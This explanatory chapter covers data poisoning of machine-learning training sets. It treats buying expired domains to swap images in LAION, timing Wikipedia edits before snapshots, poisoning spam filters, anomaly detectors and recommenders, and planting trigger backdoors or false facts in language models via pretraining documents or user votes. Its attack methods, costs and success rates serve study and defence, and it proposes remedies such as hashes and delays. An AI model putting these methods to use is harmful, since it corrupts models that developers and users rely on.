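Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images on domains they could have bought, with captions that mentioned the class, and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. They similarly paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject those pictures. The domains for each set of ten would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. They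 then trained OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, on the altered dataset.

The model gave the picture the attacker's label for 60% of the ten object classes, and the safety filter wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless pictures. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. Because training such a model is expensive, the researchers tested all the attacks in one training run. The success rates are rough, since each aim had only ten targets, but they show that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions.

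The opportunity had existed for years, so the team also looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now returned different images. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), and found one such domain among those hosting more than ten of its images. It belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. For LAION-400M they had only numerical summaries of the original images. By that measure about 175 million images had changed by April 2022. That was far too many to examine individually, so the researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is good evidence against a large, careless attack on either dataset, but the sample could easily have missed a small one.

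### Why content hashes also reject good images

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short string calculated from the contents of a file, and even the smallest change to the file produces a different one. The publisher calculates the hash when compiling the list. The user's download program calculates it again and discards the image if the two don't match. Carlini and colleagues recommend the hash function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

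The method is strict because it compares files, not what a person would see in them. If a site shrinks its pictures to make pages load faster, converts them to a new format or uploads a sharper version, the hashes no longer match, exactly as they wouldn't after an attack. The team compared the CC3M images downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

| Images in CC3M | Number |
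|---|---|
| Original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and identical to the original file | 1.1 million |

A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million available images, about 55% of the original dataset, even though the team had found no attack on the dataset.

Some of these losses are harmless. Some sites hosting images for PubFig, one of the face datasets, had replaced the photograph with a placeholder or put a watermark across the face. Others had resized the photograph, so the coordinates in the dataset no longer marked the face. A classifier trained on the unchanged PubFig images identified the person correctly in only 46.8% of the changed ones. For FaceScrub, a similar dataset, the figure was 88.2%. The amount of useful data that a hash check discards therefore varies widely between datasets.

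A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it summarises an image's appearance and changes little when someone resizes the file. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They help find harmless changes but offer little protection against deliberate substitution, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same hash as the original. Carlini and colleagues conclude that stopping the attack without losing so much data will need a new idea.

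A matching hash also proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. If an attacker had already replaced the image by then, the check would accept the poisoned image and reject the original. Publishers therefore need to calculate hashes when they collect the files. That was no longer possible for LAION-400M because the original files had not survived, so its hashes presumably describe a later download.

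The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the attack before publishing, and six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, a free program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

In December 2023 LAION withdrew LAION-5B after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child abuse images in it. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) reports that LAION had calculated image hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. By comparing these with lists of hashes from child-protection organisations, LAION removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. LAION says it used MD5 and SHA-1, both older than the SHA-256 that Carlini and colleagues recommended. It released the cleaned version, with 5.5 billion pairs, in August 2024.

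Publishing hashes protects only the users who check them. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page in October 2026, the program calculates a hash of every image it downloads but compares it with the publisher's hash only if the user enables the comparison. The instructions recommend this for people who want to be "extra safe" and warn that it will reject some good images. A user who keeps the default settings is therefore still vulnerable to split-view poisoning more than three years after the disclosure.

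### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Buying a domain is less effective against Wikipedia, where an outsider's changes to an article last only until another editor notices them. Half of all reversions happen within about five minutes of the edit. Many training sets include Wikipedia, but because it forbids crawling the live site, their developers normally use the snapshots that its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes for this purpose.

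In a frontrunning attack, the attacker makes a malicious edit to an article shortly before the snapshot program copies it. A moderator may remove the edit ten minutes later, but it remains in the snapshot and in every dataset made from that snapshot. The attack's success depends on how precisely the attacker can predict when the article will be copied and on how long bad edits usually last.

The time at which a Wikipedia snapshot would copy a given article was fairly predictable. In 2022 Wikimedia began a snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live statistics on its progress. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in numerical order, and the job took nearly a day. The speed hardly changed between snapshots, so an article's place in the previous snapshot was a good predictor of when the next one would copy it.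 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, on average, of when the article was copied.

To estimate how long bad edits last on Wikipedia, the researchers searched 18 months of its edit history, from January 2021 to June 2022, for phrases that editors commonly use when they undo a change. They used past edits because they considered it unethical to make bad edits themselves and wait for someone to remove them. They assumed that each reversion removed the edit immediately before it. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

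An attempt can fail in two ways. If the edit is too late, the program has already copied the article, and if it is too early, a moderator removes it before the copy. The researchers combined both risks in an estimate of the share of articles an attacker could poison:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{t}_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big] \cdot \Big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}\big(\hat{t}_i + a;\; t_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)$$

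$D$ is the set of articles. The attacker edits article $i$ at time $\hat{t}_i + a$, where $\hat{t}_i$ is the article's predicted copying time and $a$ is a shift applied to every prediction. Nobody outside Wikimedia knows the exact copying time, only that it lies between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The first factor is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the edit survives until the latest possible copying time. With the best value of $a$, the average over all articles is 0.065, or 6.5% of the English Wikipedia.

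Several assumptions lower this estimate. Each edit must be made before the earliest time the article could be copied and survive until the latest, and the attacker tries only once per article. Other assumptions raise it. The researchers chose $a$ with hindsight, and they ignored Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block suspicious accounts and addresses. They say these measures would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. The figure is best understood as the share of articles for which a well-timed edit would succeed if nothing else stopped the attacker. It also describes the snapshot procedure of 2022, so anyone relying on it today would need to check how Wikimedia currently makes its copies.

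The team repeated the calculation for 35 Wikipedias in other languages and found 22 easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because many languages have less other text.

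How much poisoned Wikipedia articles matter depends on the training set. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but only 1.5% of The Pile. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. If 6.5% of those articles were poisoned, they would make up about 0.004% of the documents in that corpus. Because English Wikipedia has millions of articles, that would still be hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents, far more than the few hundred that were enough to create a backdoor in some experiments.

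### Making the copying time less useful to an attacker

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the way Wikimedia makes snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. The attacker then can't predict when the program will reach an article and has to hope that the edit is still there at the right moment. If a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average and the snapshot takes 24 hours, the chance that an edit misses the snapshot is

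$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.9$$

This leaves about 10% of the edits in the snapshot. That figure isn't comparable to the 6.5% for the original attack, because the 6.5% comes from deliberately cautious bounds on an uncertain copying time, while the 10% comes from a simple average. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit after a moderator removes it.

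The second change is to hold the copy for a while before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Other people's corrections should be ignored, because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material. On the English Wikipedia, lengthening the period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, reducing vandalism in the copy by a factor of five.

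The waiting period seems the stronger remedy because it works even if the attacker knows the exact schedule, though it delays the snapshot by a day. Neither change helps against an edit that no moderator recognises as bad. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch, languages with few moderators, or wording that looks reasonable to a human reader. Carlini and colleagues sent their analysis and proposals to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

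### Crawls of the open web

Common Crawl also publishes snapshots, but it has no moderators who might remove poison before or after the copy is made. An attacker who buys an expired domain from an earlier crawl can keep poisoned pages there and wait for the crawler to return. Links on those pages can lead the crawler to pages that no earlier crawl contained. Carlini and colleagues described this combination of their two attacks but did not try it. An attacker may not need a domain, because poison can also enter through public comments. Graf and colleagues estimated that such comments could affect a larger share of the corpus than all of Wikipedia makes up.

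Common Crawl's size dilutes poisoned text, but when developers select a small part of the crawl, any poison that survives the selection becomes a larger share of what is left. A megabyte of poisoned text would be 0.00000025% of one monthly crawl. If the same megabyte passed the filters used to make CC-100, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, it would make up about 0.001% of the English part and 9.1% of the part for Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

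The earlier remedies don't work well here. A hash recorded during the crawl would only confirm that the poisoned page is the one the crawler fetched. Legitimate pages also change so much between crawls that a large change isn't suspicious. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image's caption only if the same pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard anything that appears only once. They leave open how it would work for a particular training set.

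### Poison from the supply chain

In all of these routes, the people and programs handling the data are assumed to be trustworthy. Carlini and colleagues state this assumption for dataset publishers and the makers of download tools. An attacker could instead target the supply chain, meaning the shared collections, software and storage through which data reaches a developer.

Anyone can publish a dataset on a shared repository, so an attacker could upload a poisoned one, or take over a trusted publisher's account and alter an existing one. The damage could then spread to other datasets built from it. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the billion-image collections whole and mostly used them as a source for smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B because of illegal material, it took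 down the copies and derived datasets it could reach, but could only urge other users to delete theirs. It later published data that let them find the removed links in their own copies. Recalling a poisoned dataset would be just as difficult.

Code repositories carry two risks. Models that write software learn from public code, which anyone can publish, and filters may let faulty code through, as they did with most of the code from Poison Fountain. Repositories also hold the scripts that developers use to fetch and prepare data. The image datasets PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to run that check as a separate step. The flaws in these scripts came from carelessness,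 but a malicious script could replace images during the download without changing the published list.

Compromised storage gives an attacker the most direct control. An intruder with write access to the collected data can alter it after filtering is finished. Hashes work well against this if the developer calculated them before the intrusion and checks them again immediately before training. They also have to be stored where the intruder can't change them, because an intruder who replaces both a file and its hash leaves no mismatch.

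Carlini and colleagues propose public logs as protection against dishonest or compromised suppliers. The logs would be based on certificate transparency, a system of public records that exposes false security certificates for websites. A publisher would log each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, and users could confirm that they had all received the same version. This would stop an attacker from giving a poisoned version to one developer and a clean one to everyone else.

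## Why are user-generated and streaming data so exposed?

An attacker who wants to poison a web crawl has to find out which pages the crawler will visit. But many other systems accept data directly from the public. User-generated content is text, images, ratings or reports that the public can submit, such as product reviews. Streaming data arrives continuously, and the operator uses it to update a model repeatedly. Common examples are email, network traffic and users' votes on a chatbot's answers.

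These systems need data from strangers. A spam filter has to learn what spam looks like from mail that spammers wrote. Biggio and colleagues point out that attackers usually can't edit an existing training database but can often add to it. Malware researchers, for example, collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. If they accepted samples only from people they trusted, they would miss much of the malware they want to study.

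Accounts are also cheap. An operator can limit how much each account contributes, but an attacker can open more accounts. If honest users supply $H$ items, an attacker who wants a share $q$ of the total has to supply

$$\frac{qH}{1-q}$$

items. To make up 10% of the ratings on a site with 9,000 honest ones, the attacker needs 1,000 ratings, or 100 accounts if each may submit ten. On a site with 9 million honest ratings, they would need 100,000 accounts. Small services, new products and obscure topics are therefore the easiest targets.

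Checking data usually takes longer than ingesting it. A model can learn from a new example in a fraction of a second, while a moderator may need hours or days to recognise it as fake. If the model updates after every example, it will already have learned from a fake review by the time someone deletes it the next day.

Finally, the model's output influences the data it receives next. A recommender system gets clicks only on the products it displays. People rarely look in their spam folder, so they rarely correct the filter when it puts a legitimate message there. An error can therefore produce data that reinforces it, or keep the model from getting data that would correct it.

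### A running average that moves towards the attacker

A very simple streaming model shows how this feedback helps an attacker. Suppose a monitoring program keeps a running average of a sensor reading whose true mean is 0. To keep out bad data, it accepts only readings within a distance $r$ of the current average $c$. Each accepted reading $x$ moves the average by a small step:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{x - c}{n}$$

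The number $n$ determines how long the program's memory is. An attacker supplies a share $q$ of the readings and always places them at $c + r$, the upper edge of the accepted range. The genuine readings average 0, and for now the program accepts all of them.

Each attack reading raises the average by $r/n$. This never changes, because the attacker stays exactly $r$ ahead as the average rises. Each genuine reading lowers it by $c/n$ on average, so the genuine readings pull harder the further the average has moved. It settles where the two effects balance:

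$$q\,r = (1-q)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{q\,r}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.4$ and $r = 3$, the average settles at $1.2/0.6 = 2$. If $n$ is 100, it gets halfway there after about 115 readings and 95% of the way after about 500.

Now suppose the program accepts only readings within $r$ of a fixed, trusted reference, in this case 0. The attacker can't go above $r$, so an attack reading moves the average by only $(r - c)/n$, which shrinks as the average rises. The balance becomes

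$$q\,(r - c) = (1-q)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = q\,r$$

With the same numbers, the average settles at 1.2. The table gives the result for other shares, again with $r = 3$.

| Attacker's share of the readings | Shift when the check follows the average | Shift when the check uses a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.50 |

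A fixed reference helps little against a weak attacker but a lot against a strong one. The figures in the middle column also hold only if the program still accepts every genuine reading. When the average is 2, the program accepts readings from −1 to 5, so it rejects any genuine readings below −1. Those rejections increase the attacker's share of the accepted data, which moves the average further. An attacker who supplies half the stream can bring the average to 3, where a normal reading of 0 is only just accepted. Beyond that point, the program rejects most of the data that would correct the average, and the attacker can move it as far as they like. A fixed reference prevents this because the program only accepts readings between −3 and 3, so their average can't exceed 3.

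A fixed reference becomes outdated if the true mean changes. If the sensor's normal reading gradually rises to 4, a check that follows the average can adjust, but the fixed check will reject most of the correct data. The readings alone don't show whether a slow rise is genuine or caused by an attacker.

### How much data the attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the same result for a detector often used in computer security research. It calculates the centre of its training data and flags anything more than a set radius away. If an attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the data, the expected shift of the centre never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, which is the formula above with $r = 1$. They also proved that the attacker's best strategy is to place every point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the input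 that the attacker eventually wants the detector to accept.

How long the detector keeps old data matters most when the attacker controls the whole stream. If it keeps all its data, $i$ attack points can shift the centre by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, where $n$ is the number of original training points. If it keeps only $n$ points and discards an old one for each new one, the shift can be $i/n$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, shifting the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps everything and 3,000 if it discards old points. Keeping everything makes the detector much harder to poison, but it also makes it adapt more and more slowly to genuine changes.

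Kloft and Laskov account for the possibility that the detector starts to reject genuine data. They assume that the operator monitors the false-alarm rate and, if it exceeds a limit, stops updating the detector and reloads a safe version. With this precaution, the bound rises only slightly. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, it rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

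To test whether such small shifts matter, they used 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attacks were close to normal traffic, only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary. The formula predicted that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept them. In a simulation of the attack with the 15.2% threshold, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

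The close match is good evidence for the formula, but it applies to one simple detector and an attacker who always knows the detector's exact state. Kloft and Laskov consider this assumption about the attacker reasonable because someone who can observe the same traffic can train a nearly identical detector. They also note that supplying such a large share of a busy site's traffic would be very expensive.

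### Poisoning a network monitor over several weeks

Many operators collect data for a while and then retrain, rather than updating after every data point. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for unusual traffic on Abilene, a backbone network that connected 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. It treated those patterns as normal and raised an alarm if too much of the traffic didn't fit them.

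The attacker in this study plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, and wants it to cross the network undetected. In the week before the attack, they send varying amounts of extra traffic along the same route. The method models the variation in its training data, so the retrained detector treats large fluctuations on that route as normal. To send the extra traffic, the attacker needs control of a router or of customers' computers where the traffic enters the network.

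Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the simulated floods. When the attacker increased traffic on the route by an average of 4%, the share of missed floods doubled, and with a 10% increase it reached 24%. This attacker could see only the traffic on their own link. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) also tested an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add traffic anywhere. With a 10% increase, the detector missed 38% of the floods. The researchers consider such an attacker unrealistic and used the result as an upper limit.

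A sudden increase in traffic may set off an alarm, and the operator removes everything the detector flagged before retraining. An attacker can avoid this by adding a little traffic at first and more each week. Each retrained detector then accepts slightly more than the last, just as the running average did. The researchers call this the "Boiling Frog" strategy. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

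The evidence for gradual poisoning is weaker than the evidence for the one-week attack. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. They expected the simulated traffic to be an easy case for the detector, since it contained no real long-term changes that could hide an attack.

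### A spam filter trained on correctly labelled spam

An attacker may not need to avoid detection. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sends messages containing many ordinary words, and the user correctly labels them as spam. This label causes the damage, because the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam.

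SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the score is

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word $w$, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose a user has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 50 legitimate messages and five spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If 101 new spam messages all contain the word, the score rises to 0.68, and "meeting" now counts as evidence of spam. A long message can do this to thousands of words at once.

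In the main experiment, the researchers started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages that each contained the 90,000 most frequent words from online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers concluded that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on. This helps the attacker because users who switch the filter off will see all their spam again.

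The attack used only about 1% of the messages, but they were very long. When they made up 2% of the inbox, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the total. A limit on message length would make this version much less effective, although Nelson and colleagues note that users notice the number of messages more easily than the number of words.

A second version of the attack needed less text because it targeted one expected email. For example, a company competing for a contract could send the customer spam containing its rival's name and products, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. The researchers simulated this with 300 attack messages, an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 target emails. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in a target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

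As a defence, the researchers trained small test filters with and without each new message, and rejected any message that made the filters clearly worse. This caught every message from the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because that attack affects only an email that hasn't arrived yet, so the email isn't in the test set.

All these results rest on the assumption that the organisation retrains periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its members receive. They also assume that the attacker writes the body of a message but has little control over its header, and that every attack message is labelled as spam in the training data. Nelson and colleagues regard the last assumption as a restriction on the attacker, since attack messages labelled as legitimate could also help spam reach the inbox.

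### Fake ratings in recommender systems

A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict what a customer will like. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds users whose past ratings resemble the customer's and recommends what those users rated highly. An attacker can open accounts that rate popular products much as ordinary customers do, so that the system matches them with real customers and uses their ratings in its predictions. The attacker then uses these accounts to give top marks to the product they want to promote or the lowest marks to a competitor's. Researchers call this a shilling attack.

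Products with few ratings are the easiest to promote with fake ones. Ten fake five-star ratings raise the average of a product with 20 ratings from 3.0 to 3.67, but that of a product with 2,000 ratings from 3.0 to only 3.01. Having many ratings protects popular products less under collaborative filtering, which doesn't weight all users' ratings equally. If it averages the ratings of the 20 users most similar to the customer, and eight of these are fake accounts giving five stars while the others average 3.0, the predicted rating is 3.8, however many other users have rated the product.

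These calculations assume that every rating counts equally and that anyone can submit one. If a shop counts only ratings from people who bought the product, the attacker has to buy it for each fake rating. This makes an attack on an expensive product much harder, but does little to protect a cheap app or a song.

Removing the fake accounts and their ratings may not undo the damage. While the product's rating was too high, the system recommended it to more people, and some of them bought it, clicked on it or rated it. Many did so only because of the attack, but a search for fake accounts won't find their activity because they are real customers. That activity can keep the product prominent after the cleanup.

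### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots let users vote an answer up or down, and developers can use these votes in post-training. This seems safer than letting users submit text, because users can only judge what the model writes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an attacker could use votes to teach a model false facts.

Most earlier attacks on preference data assumed a more powerful attacker, such as a contractor who writes both the questions and the answers. In this study, the attacker can write prompts and vote, like any other user. They write prompts that lead the model to give a true statement sometimes and a false one at other times, and they upvote the false one. Training then makes the false statement more likely. The attack works best when the model produces both statements about equally often, because the attacker can't upvote a false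 statement that never appears, and upvoting one that always appears teaches the model very little.

The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% of which were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples was about an invented animal. When the trained model chose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

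For false financial news, the share of wrong choices rose from 34% to about 81%. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them.

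The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot. At the usual training sizes, the false facts about the animal and the financial markets didn't appear in its answers. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, as the model used the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to teach it something that contradicts its earlier training.

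The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which trains the model on individual upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false statement in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable. Still, the experiment shows that KTO isn't the only vulnerable method.

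How far these findings apply to commercial chatbots depends on how companies use votes. The study assumes that the developer trains directly on users' votes without filtering out suspicious ones or limiting how many come from the same person. If a company allowed only a few votes per account on any one subject, a user would need many accounts to supply hundreds. GPT-5 produced the false statements about 43% of the time when prompted, but the researchers could not test how OpenAI would use votes on them. The study therefore shows that votes can change what a model treats as fact, but not that an ordinary user could do this to a major chatbot.

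### Continuous updating or scheduled retraining

An operator can either update a model with every new example or collect data and retrain on a schedule. Retraining on a schedule doesn't stop poisoning by itself. The attacks on SpamBayes and the Abilene detector both worked against models assumed to be retrained periodically, for example weekly. A fixed timetable can even help an attacker who needs to know when to act, as with Wikipedia's snapshots. But a schedule does give the operator time to check the data, compare the new model with the old one, and keep using the old one if something looks wrong.

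Kloft and Laskov suggest a compromise in which the operator stores incoming data for a period such as 24 hours and uses it to estimate the false-alarm rate before updating the detector. This doesn't require a person to look at every item, and it works well against poison that damages the model broadly enough to affect the false-alarm rate. A delay is much less useful if the poison has a correct label or affects only one future input, because waiting another day won't make it look more suspicious.

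Delay also makes the model less up to date. Suppose the true mean in the running-average example rises by 0.1 a day, and the operator holds the data for a day and retrains once a week. Ignoring any lag from the averaging itself, the model is 0.1 behind when it goes into use and 0.8 behind just before the next version replaces it. If the operator uses the delay to check each batch against a trusted reference, the damage from an attacker with 40% of the data falls from 2 to 1.2, also a difference of 0.8. For an attacker with 5% of the data, the reduction is less than 0.01. The model falls behind every week, even if nobody ever attacks.

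The pressure to update quickly is especially strong in security, because attackers change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison safeguards that are updated continually from newly observed attacks.

An operator can update some parts of a system faster than others. An email provider could block a spamming address within minutes, but add its messages to the filter's training data only after a week of checks. The training data needs more caution because a poisoned filter affects everyone's mail, while a mistaken block affects one sender and is easy to reverse. In most subjects, a chatbot gains little from training on votes immediately, since few of the facts it needs change from day to day.

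## How much poisoned data does a large language model need?

Developers train larger language models on more text. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 13 billion parameters about 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needs to supply 0.1% of that text would have to write 260 million tokens, compared with 12 million for a model with 600 million parameters. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus helps the attacker, because it draws on more pages that strangers can add text to.

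Early pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data. One of their backdoors made a model answer with gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger, which researchers call a denial-of-service attack because the user gets nothing useful. The backdoor still worked after two stages of clean post-training, and without the trigger the models behaved just like unpoisoned ones. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), this attack worked with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned.

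Zhang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same amount of text, so 0.1% of the corpus was always the same number of tokens. Their experiment therefore couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### 250 documents in models of four sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. To vary corpus size separately from model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with each combination and ran each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

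The team used the gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. After training, the researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the model's outputs. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, and it rises sharply when a model starts writing gibberish. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50, which meant noticeably degraded text, as a successful attack.

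The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The team tested no number in between, so the threshold for this attack could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison's share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

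For the model with 600 million parameters, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The share differed by a factor of more than 20, but the backdoor worked about equally well. It also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents.

This is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed share of the training data, but only for a simple backdoor. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach such a model a complex routine for stealing data.

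The length of each document also matters. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on. But 250 comments of 37.5 words contain only about 12,500 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' attempts with 100 documents failed even with about 168,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments this short would be enough.

### Why the count may matter more than the share

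In the simplified classifier described earlier, only examples containing the trigger affected the trigger's weight. Something similar may explain why extra clean text makes so little difference here. If so, the strength of the backdoor depends on how often the model has trained on the poison.

Souly and colleagues found further support for this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. In each case, the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, even though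 the last copy had trained on about four times as much clean data as the first.

Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, a hundred poisoned examples in one batch would have much less effect than a hundred spread across different batches. The number required therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poisoned examples are distributed, so 250 isn't a general threshold.

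The share matters more when the attacker wants to damage a model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. In their theory, training on a mixture minimises a weighted average of two losses:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

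Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. If the poison moves $\theta$ away from values that suit clean text, training on clean data moves it back. Adding clean data lowers $\varepsilon$ and reduces the damage. Clean data may do little to counteract a backdoor, though, because it has no examples of how to respond to the trigger.

The team found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data. They were surprised that the exponent $a$ wasn't a whole number. The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2, because a small shift away from the parameters that best fit clean data has almost no effect on the loss. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter.

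Halder and colleagues trace the different exponent to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. They worked this out exactly for a model much simpler than a language model. For one such distribution, with a tail parameter of 4, halving the poison rate cuts the damage by 65% if data is plentiful, but by only 37% if the model has about as many features as examples. They offer the link to real language models as a hypothesis. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies and didn't measure backdoors, so their results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues.

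Slanted opinions might be expected to fall in between, because clean text also discusses Boeing and Airbus and should counteract planted comments that favour one of them. The model-training experiment by Graf and colleagues allows a rough check, although they didn't design it for this. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and planted comments at three shares, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the model's size and the share. The last column of the table shows how much more often the poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

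| Model size | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
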